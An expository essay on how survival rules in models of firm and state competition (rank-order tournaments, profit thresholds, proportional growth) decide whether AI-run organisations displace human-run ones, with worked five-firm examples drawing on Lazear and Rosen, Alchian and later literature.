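# Rank-order tournaments and selection intensity in models of firm and state survival

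## Survival by rank, by threshold and by growth

Models of competition among firms or states usually contain a survival rule, which determines which organisations continue after each round. Economists have used such rules since the middle of the twentieth century, partly to explain how efficient practices can become common in an industry where nobody understands why they work. Survival rules also underlie some recent arguments that organisations that let artificial intelligence (AI) make their decisions will outperform and eventually replace those that humans still run. Whether that conclusion follows depends a great deal on which survival rule is assumed.

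In a hypothetical market, two groups of firms sell the same product in the same towns, with similar staff and equipment. The AI-run firms have delegated their decisions on prices, hiring and investment to AI systems. In the human-run firms, people still make the main decisions, even if they consult AI or other software. If delegation makes the AI-run firms slightly more efficient, what else has to be true before the human-run firms disappear?

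The edge is the average performance advantage of AI-run over human-run organisations. A human-run firm may still beat an AI-run one, and how often that happens depends on the spread, which is the standard deviation of performance among organisations of the same type (roughly, how far a typical one lies from their average). Luck adds to the spread, as do other differences between firms, such as a good location or a bad sales manager. When the spread is wide compared with the edge, many human-run firms outperform many AI-run ones.

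The rest of the answer lies in the survival rule, and a small example is enough to show how much turns on it.

### Five firms under three rules

Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm are invented firms with equal shares of one market. When people run all five, their yearly profits are 97, 104, 105, 101 and 103 million dollars respectively. Dogwood and Elm then delegate to AI, and each firm's yearly profit rises by 5 million dollars. The three human-run firms now average 102 million and the two AI-run firms 107 million, an edge of 5 million, or about 5 per cent.

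Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives early in 2026 for *Firm Data on AI*. Nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's employment or productivity so far, and the full group expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years. These answers are only a rough guide to what a small edge might be, because they cover every kind of AI use, not just delegation, and because a small change in productivity can change a thin profit a lot.

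| Firm | Run by | Profit before delegation | Profit after | Rank rule (best two survive) | Threshold rule (profit above zero) | Proportional rule (market share after one round, from 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | humans | 97 | 97 | closes | survives | 18.7% |
| Birch | humans | 104 | 104 | closes | survives | 20.0% |
| Cedar | humans | 105 | 105 | closes | survives | 20.2% |
| Dogwood | AI | 101 | 106 | survives | survives | 20.4% |
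| Elm | AI | 103 | 108 | survives | survives | 20.8% |

Under a rank rule, a fixed number or fraction of organisations survives, and the best performers are chosen whatever the margin. If two of the five firms continue, Elm and Dogwood survive and all three human-run firms close, even though Cedar is only a million dollars behind Dogwood. The edge caused the closures of Birch and Cedar, which would otherwise have been the two survivors. Ash was last before anyone delegated and would have closed anyway. Raising the edge from 5 million to 500 million would not change which firms close. That depends instead on the survival fraction, the share of organisations that survives a round. If three of the five continue, the edge pushes out only Birch. If four continue, only Ash closes, so the edge causes no closures.

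Under a threshold rule, every organisation above a fixed standard survives. If the standard is zero profit, all five firms survive, as they would have without the edge. As long as one firm's profit does not depend on another's, an edge can lift the firm that has it above the standard but cannot push a rival below it.

In real markets, profits do depend on rivals. Suppose a price war takes 100 million off every firm's profit. Ash then makes a loss of 3 million and closes, while Birch and Cedar survive with profits of 4 million and 5 million. If the price war takes 105.5 million, all three human-run firms close and both AI-run firms narrowly survive. A threshold rule can therefore reproduce the result of a rank rule, but only with the further assumption that profits fall far enough to bring every firm close to the threshold.

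The two rules can also part company in the other direction, when even the best performer falls short of the standard. Andon Labs, a research group that tests AI agents in business, had three AI models run 15 real businesses for 77 hours in late 2026, with $1,000 of capital for each business and no human help. All 15 lost money, as Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reported. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business and not one sale. A rule that keeps the best model would keep Astra, and a zero-profit standard would shut all 15 businesses. (All of the businesses were AI-run, so the test gives no estimate of the edge.)

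Under the proportional rule, organisations grow or shrink in proportion to how far their performance is above or below the average, with no cut-off. In the example, average profit is 104 million, and a firm whose profit is a given percentage above or below that average gains or loses the same percentage of its market share. Ash loses a little over one percentage point of market share, Birch stays level and Cedar gains. Together the human-run firms go from 60 per cent of the market to just under 59.

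These small changes accumulate. As the better firms gain weight, the average slowly rises, and Birch and eventually Cedar start to shrink too. If profits never changed, the human-run firms would hold about 49 per cent of the market after ten rounds, 22 per cent after fifty and 7 per cent after a hundred. With one round a year, they would decline steadily for a century without any firm closing, unless the model also included a minimum size. A firm can also lose market share while growing. *Levels of structural change* (2020), an analysis of Chinese industry, splits growth in absolute size into the growth of the whole and the shift in shares. In a market that grows by 3 per cent a year, the three human-run firms would together be about 1 per cent larger after the first round. Some AI arguments use growth rather than rank. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni,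 2026) considers AI variants that keep more resources and therefore spread at the expense of those that keep fewer.

The theories of prizes awarded by rank and of survival by realised profit come from two economics papers, neither of which discusses AI. Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981) is about pay within firms, and the losers in its tournaments receive a smaller prize instead of disappearing. Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) is about survival by profit in markets, and it has passages that fit each of the three rules.

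### The four parts of a survival model

Besides a survival rule, a model has to specify what the rule measures, how noisy that measure is, and what replaces the organisations that fail.

The example measured profit. Other models use productivity or size, and for states the measure might be military strength or tax revenue. An AI-run firm could well have an edge on one measure and none on another, for instance if quicker decisions raised both its sales and its losses from mistakes. Measuring fitness by growth is circular. *Levels of structural change* points out that fitness is not directly observable, so theoretical models equate it with a firm's capabilities, market share or productivity, whereas in the data relative fitness is identical to the growth rate. On that definition the fittest firms grow fastest in any economy, so finding that they do is no evidence that markets reward efficiency,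 let alone delegation.

Noise is the difference between the measured result and the quality that is supposed to matter. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) compares a wolverine that catches the slowest reindeer in a herd with an avalanche that buries reindeer at random. Both thin the herd, but only the wolverine makes the survivors faster on average. Markets remove firms in both ways. If Ash, the weakest of the five firms, had happened to win a contract worth 20 million dollars that year, it would have ranked first with 117 million, and Dogwood would have closed under the rank rule despite its edge. Ash would then have been the only human-run firm to survive, although it was the worst of the three.

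Modellers can often choose the rule that decides which firms survive. *The Production Function* describes a market in which firms together plan to produce more than customers can buy, so some firms must exit. The modeller can remove the smallest firms first, which is a rank rule, or scale back every firm's output and remove those that fall below zero, which is a threshold rule. The text also leaves room for other rules. This freedom is reasonable in a general account of how firms enter and leave markets, but if the question is whether human-run firms die out, the choice of rule may by itself determine the answer.

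The remaining part is the replacement rule, which determines what fills the places of failed organisations. After the best-two round, only Dogwood and Elm are left and three places are empty. If copies of the survivors fill them, all five firms in the next round are AI-run, and the population stays that way. If three new founders open human-run firms, the market returns to its starting mix of three human-run and two AI-run firms, and this cycle could repeat indefinitely. With no replacement, the population shrinks. Hodgson and Knudsen observe that repeated culling uses up the variety it works on and must stop, at the latest when one member or none is left, unless some other process supplies new variety. In *The role of selection processes*, Knudsen (2019) simulated organisations and found that the difference between culling a population and letting its members produce successors had important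 consequences for how productivity and fitness developed.

### Incentive, elimination and conversion

Human-run organisations can become rarer in more than one way, and the number left is not enough to tell which one occurred.

An organisation has an incentive to delegate whenever it would do better by delegating. In the example, delegating is worth 5 million dollars a year to each firm under all three survival rules, including the threshold rule, under which no firm's survival is at stake. The directors of Cedar may still choose not to delegate, because they distrust the technology, like making decisions or are content with 105 million. The survival rule determines whether Cedar can survive that choice.

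Elimination means that human-run organisations cease to exist because they performed worse. It does not require anybody to respond to an incentive. Alchian imagined that wages rise and every businessman truthfully reports that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour relative to capital would still have lower costs and a better chance of survival, so the average firm would come to use less labour even though no firm had changed. Hodgson and Knudsen similarly distinguish selection, which changes the make-up of a population while its members keep their properties, from learning and experiment, which change the members themselves. They extend the argument from firms to nation states and civilisations.

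The last case is conversion, in which a human-run organisation survives by becoming AI-run. Suppose Cedar's directors foresee the others' results and delegate in time. Cedar's profit rises to 110 million, the highest of the five, and Dogwood, which had delegated earlier, closes in its place. If Ash and Birch delegate as well, the five profits become 102, 109, 110, 106 and 108 million. Once every firm has delegated, no firm has an advantage from it, so Cedar and Birch survive and three firms close, just as if none had delegated. The only difference is that both survivors are now AI-run.

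Under the zero-profit threshold, the same five firms might all delegate simply for the extra 5 million, leaving no human-run firms even though none had closed. Growth in the share of AI-run firms is just as ambiguous. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) applies the proportional rule to trading behaviours, using the same equation for imitation, which converts traders, and for capital flows, which increase the capital of traders who already behave that way.

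The difference affects what people could still do about the outcome. If delegation turns out badly, the owners of a converted firm may be able to take decisions back, at least while they keep the legal power and the competence to do so, but a firm that has closed has no such option. Yet incentive and elimination are easily combined in one argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), for example, says that decision-makers will face pressure to reduce human involvement and that those who resist will eventually be displaced. The pressure is an incentive, but displacement also requires a survival rule.

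Economists who study productivity have long had to separate similar processes in real data. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, divide the change in an industry's average productivity into improvement within surviving firms, shifts of market share among them, the entry of new firms and the exit of old ones. In Slovenian manufacturing, where productivity rose by 40 to 50 per cent between 1995 and 2000, they found that older methods misjudged the contribution of entry and exit by up to 10 percentage points of growth. Conversion to AI would appear in such figures as a change within surviving firms, combined with every other improvement those firms had made. Separating the two would require separate records of who makes the decisions.

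## How rank-order prizes work in Lazear and Rosen's model

The theory of the rank rule is most developed in labour economics, where the prize is usually a promotion rather than survival. A vice-president's salary may triple on the day they become president of a company, even though their skills have barely changed. Lazear and Rosen interpret the president's salary as a prize. It can be worth paying even if it exceeds what the president now produces, because everyone who hopes to get the job works harder. The same mathematics can describe organisations that compete to survive, with some important changes.

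### Two workers and two prizes

Two workers, j and k, compete for a promotion. Before the contest, each decides how much skill to acquire. The average output that comes with this skill is μ, and acquiring it costs C(μ), with each further unit costing more than the last. Actual output also depends on luck:

q = μ + ε

The luck term ε averages zero, has a spread of σ and is independent for each worker. The employer sees each worker's output q but cannot tell how much of it came from skill. The worker with the higher q receives the prize W₁, and the other receives the smaller prize W₂. The employer fixes both prizes in advance, so the margin of victory does not affect pay.

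Worker j wins if j's lead in skill, μj − μk, is larger than k's lead in luck, εk − εj. If G(x) is the probability that this difference in luck is less than x, then j wins with probability G(μj − μk).

The winning margin does not affect pay, but each worker still has a reason to produce more because neither knows beforehand how close the contest will be. An extra unit of skill raises a worker's pay when it turns a narrow defeat into a narrow win. *Robust Tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2025) traces the incentives in such contests to these near ties. The density g, the slope of G, measures how likely they are. One more unit of skill raises j's chance of winning by about g(μj − μk).

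In the basic model workers care only about their expected income. Each therefore acquires skill until the cost of one more unit, C′, equals the gap between the prizes times the extra chance of winning it:

C′(μj) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(μj − μk)

Luck is as likely to favour one worker as the other, so k gains just as much from one more unit as j does. If their costs are also the same, they choose the same skill, and the lead is zero:

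C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

Only the gap between the prizes appears in this condition. Adding $10,000 to both would attract more people to the contest but would not change how anyone prepares for it.

For normally distributed luck, g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.28/σ. If the prize gap is $100,000 and σ is 10 units of output, an extra unit of skill raises the chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points, which is worth $2,800. If the cost of an extra unit starts at zero and rises by $100 with each unit, each worker acquires about 28 units and spends about $40,000 in total.

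After all this spending, each worker still has an even chance of winning, because their skills are equal, G(0) is one half, and the outcome depends only on luck. Each would be $40,000 better off if neither had prepared, but if only one held back, that worker would lose more in expected prize money than they saved.

The employer gains because both workers produce more. Lazear and Rosen show that competition between employers sets the prize gap so that the last unit of skill costs as much as it is worth to the firm. If that unit is worth V, the gap is V/g(0). Paying workers for each unit they produce would lead to the same amount of skill, so letting luck decide the winner does not reduce efficiency in this setting.

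### Too much luck and too little

More luck weakens the incentive to acquire skill because it makes near ties rarer. If the spread of luck in the example doubles to 20 units, an extra unit of skill raises the chance of winning by only 1.4 percentage points, and the workers acquire 14 units of skill instead of 28. The employer would have to double the gap between the prizes to restore the old level of skill.

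A larger variance does not always lower effort. In *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) compare two distributions of luck on the same range, one with most of its weight in the middle and the other with most of it at the two ends. The second has three times the variance, yet both produce the same effort in winner-take-all contests of two or three players. With two players, this is because near ties are equally common under both distributions. Under the second, both players are often very lucky or both very unlucky.

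The contest stops working if luck matters too little. If the spread in the example falls to 5 units, the formula gives 56 units of skill each, at a cost of about $160,000 per worker, for an even chance of an extra $100,000. Either worker would do better to acquire no skill and take the losing prize. But if both did so, each could raise their chances at little cost by acquiring some skill, and the escalation would start again, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. Lazear and Rosen conclude that "Contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor", and compare this to the saying that a horse race needs a difference of opinion.

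A similar effect appears in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models two states that can either race to build superintelligent AI or pause. The model includes uncertainty about the capability needed to build it. When this uncertainty is low, a leading state can be confident of winning, which encourages it to race. Moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational under a wider range of conditions.

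### Fixed standards and shared shocks

An employer could also pay the higher amount to anyone whose output reaches a fixed standard, instead of comparing two workers. Lazear and Rosen find that this gives the same incentive as a contest if the standard and the pay gap are chosen suitably. The gap can be smaller than in a contest because the result depends on only one worker's luck. If the standard equals the workers' average output, one more unit of skill raises the chance of passing by 0.40/σ, compared with 0.28/σ for the chance of winning a contest. A gap of about $71,000 then gives the same incentive as a $100,000 gap in a contest.

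In a contest exactly one of the two workers wins, whereas with a fixed standard set at their average, both pass a quarter of the time and both fail a quarter of the time. If both become more skilled and the standard doesn't change, both are more likely to pass, but in a contest their improvements cancel. Employers can also combine the two schemes. In Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang's *Tournaments with Reserve Performance*, a worker must both rank high and pass a minimum standard. When luck is normally distributed, the best minimum is the most common level of performance, and the best scheme gives the whole prize to the top performer.

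Some luck affects everyone. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, give the example of salespeople whose results all depend on conditions in their region, which head office cannot observe. A bad year that lowers every salesperson's results by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged, so it does not affect who wins each prize in a tournament.

Green and Stokey assume that workers dislike risk. If there is no shared shock, an employer does better to pay each worker by their own output, because a tournament would just add their rivals' luck to the risk they bear. If the shared shock is uncertain enough, the tournament is better. With enough workers in the tournament, the employer does almost as well as if it could observe the shock directly.

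The price war among the five firms was also a shared shock, and it left their ranking unchanged. Mistakes that every firm makes wouldn't change the ranking either if they cost each firm the same amount, as could happen if all the firms relied on one AI model. If only some firms used the model, its failures would push them down the ranking.

### An edge in a single contest

Suppose now that the contestants are no longer equal, and that one is AI-run with an edge of 0.1σ over its human-run rivals. If luck is normally distributed, its chance of beating a single rival is G(0.1σ), or 52.8 per cent. In the example of five firms, the edge of $5 million was nearly 1.8 times the spread of their profits before anyone delegated. With normally distributed luck, a firm with an edge that large relative to the spread would beat a single human-run rival about nine times in ten.

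| Edge | Chance of beating one human-run rival | Chance of coming first against 99 human-run rivals |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 1.0% |
| 0.1σ | 52.8% | 1.3% |
| 0.5σ | 63.8% | 3.2% |
| 1σ | 76.0% | 8.2% |
| 2σ | 92.1% | 32% |

The last column shows that the best contestant can be very unlikely to win a winner-take-all contest. Among 99 rivals of equal quality, the luckiest will typically perform about 2.5σ above their average. An organisation with an edge of 0.1σ needs luck of about 2.4σ to match that. Its chance of winning is more than a quarter higher than any single rival's, but it still loses almost 99 times in 100. Even an organisation with an edge of 1σ loses more than nine times in ten.

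The more AI-run organisations there are, the more likely it is that one of them wins. If 50 of the 100 are AI-run with an edge of 0.1σ, one of them wins about 56 per cent of the time. Only repeated contests can make such differences much larger.

These figures also depend on how luck is distributed. Under the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the normal and underlies another widely used contest model, a contestant with an edge of 0.1σ comes first among 100 about 1.1 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent under the normal. Ryvkin and Drugov's *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* shows that the distribution of luck also determines how additional competitors affect effort.

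Lazear and Rosen also consider workers who differ in how easily they can acquire skill. An uneven match is less likely to be close, so both contestants have less reason to prepare unless the employer widens the gap between prizes or gives the weaker one a head start. If everyone knows which worker is stronger, the head start that emerges in a competitive labour market is about half the difference in skill. For a difference of 0.1σ, that would cut the stronger worker's chance of winning from 52.8 to 51.4 per cent. The stronger worker keeps some advantage because they also produce more.

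If workers know their own abilities but employers don't, weaker workers prefer to enter contests meant for stronger ones, because the larger prizes more than make up for the smaller chance of winning. Employers then need credentials or past results to sort the workers. When firms compete with each other, usually nobody sorts them or awards head starts, although regulation can have a similar effect. For example, a law requiring human approval of certain AI decisions would reduce an AI-run firm's advantage.

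### When the losing prize is exit

To turn this into a contest for survival, suppose Cedar and Dogwood, two of the five invented firms, are both still human-run, and the market has room for only the one with the higher profit. Before the contest, each can raise its average profit by delegating.

A firm might let AI systems choose which projects to pursue but leave final approval to people, or it might let them make both decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) distinguishes these two steps in AI research and reports that people still set the higher-level directions and make the important go/no-go decisions.

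In this version μ is the average profit that delegation adds, and C(μ) is the cost of the human control that the firm gives up, in money terms. Its owners might put a price on control because they want to be able to correct mistakes, or simply because they want to run their own company. The gap between the prizes becomes S, the value of survival: what the firm is worth to its owners if it continues, minus what they would recover if it closed. Both firms delegate until

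C′(μ) = S × g(0)

Suppose survival is worth $1 billion and the spread of profits is $50 million. Adding $1 million to average profit raises a firm's chance of survival by 0.56 percentage points, which is worth $5.6 million. Both firms therefore keep delegating until the next million of profit would cost $5.6 million in lost control. If that cost starts at zero and rises by $0.2 million with each million of profit, they stop when delegation has added $28 million to average profit. Each has then given up control worth about $80 million, and each still has an even chance of survival. (The extra profit itself is left aside here. It would be a further reason to delegate and would repay part of the loss.)

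Cedar and Dogwood would both prefer an agreement not to delegate, but each could gain by breaking it. If Cedar alone refuses to delegate, Dogwood has slightly less reason to delegate and stops at about $26 million. Cedar keeps control worth $80 million, but its chance of survival falls to about 35 per cent, a loss worth $145 million. The incentive to delegate is therefore strong. If both firms delegate, the survivor is converted, as among the five firms, but luck alone decides which firm survives.

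The closest precedent for this adaptation is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. A team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions, and the highest score wins. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, competition leads them to cut precautions. When capability and precautions both range from 0 to 1, two teams settle on precautions of one half, and five teams on one fifth. The winner's AI then has a 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster with two teams and an 80 per cent chance with five, while each team's chance of winning is still one in two or one in five. Unknown capability plays the same role as luck in Lazear and Rosen's model. If it varied twice as much, two teams would take full precautions, because cutting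 them would improve a team's chance of winning too little to justify the risk.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to the period between the automation of AI engineering and the arrival of AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that speeds up improves its odds of commercial leadership, but if all labs speed up together, the prize is no larger. Unlike Cedar and Dogwood in the example, each lab also puts others at risk, because it bears only part of the risk of catastrophe that its speed adds. In the model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, whereas a common rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch it to 69 months. These numbers illustrate the mechanism rather than measure it, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would devote half their computing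 power to research.

In Lazear and Rosen's model an employer chooses the prizes, and competition makes it choose well. Nobody sets the prizes in these contests for survival. If an extra million of profit is worth exactly a million to society, and lost control harms only the owners, the efficient gap for Cedar and Dogwood would be $177 million. They would then stop delegating once another million of profit required giving up control worth a million, at an average gain of $5 million. The value of survival is instead $1 billion, which leads them to delegate far more. In a riskier industry, with a spread above $282 million, the same $1 billion would lead them to delegate too little. Contests for survival therefore don't generally lead to the right amount of delegation, or to too much.

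Under a rank rule with several survivors, all of them receive the same prize and the rest receive nothing. *Robust Tournaments* notes that an organiser who knew the distribution of luck and wanted to maximise effort would choose prizes of this form, although the number of prizes would also have to be right. A rank rule for survival can therefore create strong pressure to delegate without anyone intending it.

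The original model also has only one period. Lazear and Rosen treat a whole career as a single contest, with luck that lasts a lifetime. They explain in their 1979 working paper that if luck were fresh every year, workers could offset bad years with savings from good ones. A firm that closes after one bad year can't do this. Surviving firms can watch their rivals and change how much they delegate, whereas workers in the model commit themselves before they know who their opponent is.

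Finally, the losers in Lazear and Rosen's model are still paid, and they survive. Workers who expect to end up worse off can decline to enter, which limits how much a contest can require of them. Cedar and Dogwood can't opt out, because a firm that doesn't compete has to close anyway. The threat of closure might also tempt them to gamble or to sabotage each other, whereas workers in the basic model can only invest in skill. Their contest also leaves the market with one fewer firm, and the model has no rule for replacing it.

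## Alchian's theory of selection by realised profit

The workers in Lazear and Rosen's model know the odds well enough to calculate how much skill is worth acquiring. Three decades earlier, Alchian asked what economists could still predict if nobody in a market could make such calculations. He thought they could predict a good deal, because firms survive or fail on their results, whatever their owners intended.

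Alchian's theory came out of a dispute in the 1940s over whether businessmen weigh the cost of each extra unit against what it earns, as textbooks assumed. Richard Lester argued that they don't and that the textbook theory was therefore wrong, while Fritz Machlup defended the theory by arguing that they do. Alchian later called both positions irrelevant. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces Alchian's doubts about calculation to his work at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. There he tested the formulas that manufacturers used to predict how much labour an aircraft would take to build. For a run of 1,000 planes, the predictions were wrong by 25 per cent on average, so they gave no basis for choosing between two plans that differed by less than that.

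### Profit before and after the event

Suppose a firm must choose between two projects. One earns $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the other earns $8 million, with a standard deviation of $2 million. If results are normally distributed, the riskier project earns more about 54 per cent of the time, but it also makes a loss about 31 per cent of the time, which the safer one almost never does. For Alchian, it makes no sense to ask which project maximises profit, because each offers a range of possible profits and the ranges overlap. Which range the owners prefer depends on how they feel about risk. Delegation is the same kind of choice when the spread of results is wide compared with the average advantage.

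In Alchian's theory, firms that realise a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear, regardless of whether the profit came from careful analysis, habit or luck. Alchian adds that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful and well informed.

Alchian imagines thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads chosen at random to show that an economist can make predictions even if nobody in the market has foresight. Only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which one can predict where the traffic will soon be, without knowing anything about the drivers. If the petrol supplies then move to another road, the traffic moves too, although no driver has changed route.

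The example works only if some travellers chose the right road. It also makes recovery look easier than it is in business. A stranded driver can set off again when petrol arrives, but a closed firm usually can't reopen when conditions become favourable, so a new pattern may not emerge until new firms enter.

### How long luck can last

Alchian argues that the great age of many firms does not prove that their success is more than luck. He illustrates this with a game devised by the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

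The game works like a threshold rule in a market where nobody has any skill. The winner of the first toss is like a firm with one unit of capital, which gains or loses a unit every second and closes when it has nothing left. Nine pairs in ten finish within a minute, and fewer than one in 200 last the first day. The pairs that remain have usually built up a large lead, which protects them from finishing soon. The share of pairs still playing falls slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so a tenth as many remain after a hundred times as long. A pair that has played for ten years has about a 70 per cent chance of playing for another ten.

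For Alchian, a business's survival for a hundred years is not evidence of foresight unless we know how many businesses started and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. Likewise, very high profits at a few AI-run firms would not show that such firms have an edge unless we also knew how many had started and failed.

### When no firm changes its mind

In Alchian's wage example, higher wages change the average firm even though no firm adjusts its workforce. Suppose every firm in an industry sells $100 million of goods a year. Half the firms are labour-heavy and spend $60 million on wages and $36 million on machinery. The other half are machine-heavy and spend $30 million on wages and $66 million on machinery. Every firm makes a $4 million profit.

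Wages now rise by 10 per cent, which raises costs to $102 million in the labour-heavy firms and $99 million in the machine-heavy ones. If prices stay the same, the labour-heavy firms lose $2 million a year and eventually close, while the machine-heavy firms still make $1 million. The surviving firms use far less labour per dollar of machinery than the average firm did before. Asking the owners how they had reacted would not have revealed this shift, so Alchian concludes that questionnaires cannot settle whether the textbook theory predicts correctly.

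Delegation can spread in the same way. Suppose that half the firms are AI-run and half human-run, only because of their founders' tastes, and that each makes a profit of $4 million. Managers' salaries then rise, which costs each human-run firm $6 million and each AI-run firm, which employs fewer managers, $3 million. The human-run firms make losses and close. Every remaining firm is AI-run, although no firm has converted and no director has responded to an incentive to delegate. This can happen even if all executives say in a survey that they will never hand over their decisions.

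For this to happen, some firms must already be AI-run, and each firm must keep making decisions in the same way. The change in costs must also be large enough. If costs had risen by only $3 million for each human-run firm and $1.5 million for each AI-run firm, all the firms would have stayed profitable, and under a threshold rule the mix would not have changed. If courts made firms fully liable for their AI systems' mistakes and insurance premiums rose, the AI-run firms might fail instead.

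### A threshold or a race?

Alchian is less clear about how good a firm's results have to be. He writes that "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success", which is a threshold rule. The travellers fit this reading, since there is petrol for everyone on the right road and one driver's success takes nothing from another. In the next paragraph, however, he compares the market to a race in which "the award goes to the relatively fastest", even if none of the runners is trying hard, which sounds like a rank rule. Later, he describes the firms best suited to new conditions growing relative to the others and becoming the prevailing type, as they would under the proportional rule.

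These passages are compatible if a firm's profit depends on how its costs compare with its rivals' costs. Suppose, for example, that each of the five invented firms sells a million units at $200, and that customers want five million units in total, whatever the price. The firms' profits after Dogwood and Elm delegated then imply unit costs of $103 for Ash, $96 for Birch, $95 for Cedar, $94 for Dogwood and $92 for Elm.

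If no firm can make more than a million units, customers need all five. A firm that already sells everything it can make has no reason to cut its price, so the price stays high and all five survive.

Now suppose each firm can expand to 2.5 million units. Elm and Dogwood can then supply the whole market together. As long as the price is above $95, Cedar also wants to sell, so the firms offer more than buyers want and one of them cuts its price. The price stops falling somewhere between $94 and $95, say at $94.50, where only Elm and Dogwood can still make a profit. This is the price war that closed all three human-run firms in the earlier example.

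The number of survivors depends on how much each firm can supply. If each could make 1.7 million units, customers would need three firms, the price would stop falling at about $95, and Cedar would just break even. If demand grew to 12.5 million units and each firm could make 2.5 million, customers would need all five again, and the price would have to cover even Ash's costs. Price competition therefore turns a threshold into a rank rule only when the better firms can expand enough to meet demand without the others.

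It may also fail to do so because the products differ. If customers would pay $2 more per unit to buy from a firm run by people, Cedar's cost of $95 would be equivalent to a cost of $93. With room for two firms, Elm and Cedar would survive and Dogwood would close. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, give a more extreme case, in which each of two firms is the only producer of something consumers can't do without. Neither firm can drive out the other, however badly the other is run, because the price of a product would rise without limit as its supply fell toward zero. And firms that could undercut their rivals may prefer to keep the price at $200 and take the larger margin.

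Alchian knew that strong enough competition could make positive profit the same as maximum profit. He refused to rely on this because he considered perfect competition a very implausible assumption. His theory therefore supports the claim that strong price competition eliminates slightly weaker firms, but it does not establish how common such competition is.

### Enke, Friedman and Penrose

Stephen Enke, the colleague who had urged Alchian to publish, was more willing than Alchian to assume strong competition. In a 1951 article, which Blume and Easley quote at length in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), he argued that where firms actively compete, only those that have come close to the best possible position, by luck or skill, survive in the long run. They earn normal profits, just enough to keep their owners' money in the business. Economists can then make predictions about the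 whole industry as if every firm knew how to maximise its profit. Enke excluded isolated monopolies from this argument.

In the five-firm market, Elm's cost of $92 is low enough to beat the other four. But if a new firm could supply everyone at a cost of $90, the price would fall below $92 and Elm would close as well, whether or not an AI runs it. Enke's conclusion requires this to happen repeatedly until nobody can do much better. For that, conditions must stay the same for long enough, and somebody must find a near-best method. As Blume and Easley point out, selection can't favour firms that maximise profit if there are none.

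Milton Friedman reached a similar conclusion in 1953 by considering how firms grow. He argued that a business that happens to act like a well-informed profit maximiser prospers and gains the resources to expand, while one that doesn't loses resources and can continue only with outside money. This is close to the proportional rule. The argument requires successful firms to reinvest their profits and the same behaviour to remain profitable as they grow. It also fails if owners, banks or governments keep covering the losses of unprofitable firms.

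Under both arguments, a human-run firm with the same prices, costs and output as its AI-run rivals would survive just as well. To conclude that human-run firms will disappear, one must also assume that people can't come close enough to the best decisions, or that employing them to make decisions costs too much.

Edith Penrose, later known for her own theory of how firms grow, objected to the comparison with biology. Alchian had likened successful firms to plants that grow on the sunny side of a building without wanting to. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, sets out Penrose's case from 1952. She argued that an analogy can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that firms differ from plants because the people in them act on purpose. She also warned that talk of natural laws makes the growth of firms seem inevitable and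 draws attention away from human decisions, ethics and public policy. In a footnote she quoted John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, who called the growth of a large business merely "a survival of the fittest".

Her objection matters most if people can foresee how selection will work and respond to it. The owners of human-run firms might merge, find customers who value human judgement or press for new laws. If they can do none of these things, a theory that leaves out their intentions loses little.

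Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biological analogy, which he had added because readers of an early draft thought it would help. The coin-tossing game and the wage example support his reply, since neither needs biology. But critics including Penrose and Sidney Winter noted that he never explained what makes a firm's behaviour persist, as genes make a plant's traits persist.

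Penrose replied that Alchian had to bring in intense competition from outside his theory, according to *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*, a student conference paper (Garcia Gojon, 2023). If firms act at random, it is unclear why they would compete hard enough to eliminate all but the best. In the five-firm market, for example, somebody has to decide to expand and undercut Cedar.

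Garcia Gojon illustrates the problem using a market of two firms that choose their inputs and products at random. A firm that makes a loss closes, and a newcomer takes its place and chooses at random again. A firm that at least breaks even carries on as before. The market ends up at the most profitable combination only about one time in six. Otherwise it settles on a less profitable one, because no newcomer can challenge the firms once both are breaking even. Two firms are too few to represent a real industry, and a stream of new competitors would change the result. But Penrose thought Alchian had assumed those competitors without explaining them.

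### When the better firm loses

Enke and Friedman described in words how selection should work, and later economists built models to check whether it does. In Blume and Easley's model, firms can't borrow or sell shares, so each can buy only as many inputs as its owner's reinvested earnings will pay for. The model supports Friedman when two firms have the same technology and equally patient owners. If one maximises profit and the other repeatedly does worse, the weaker firm's share of capital shrinks towards zero.

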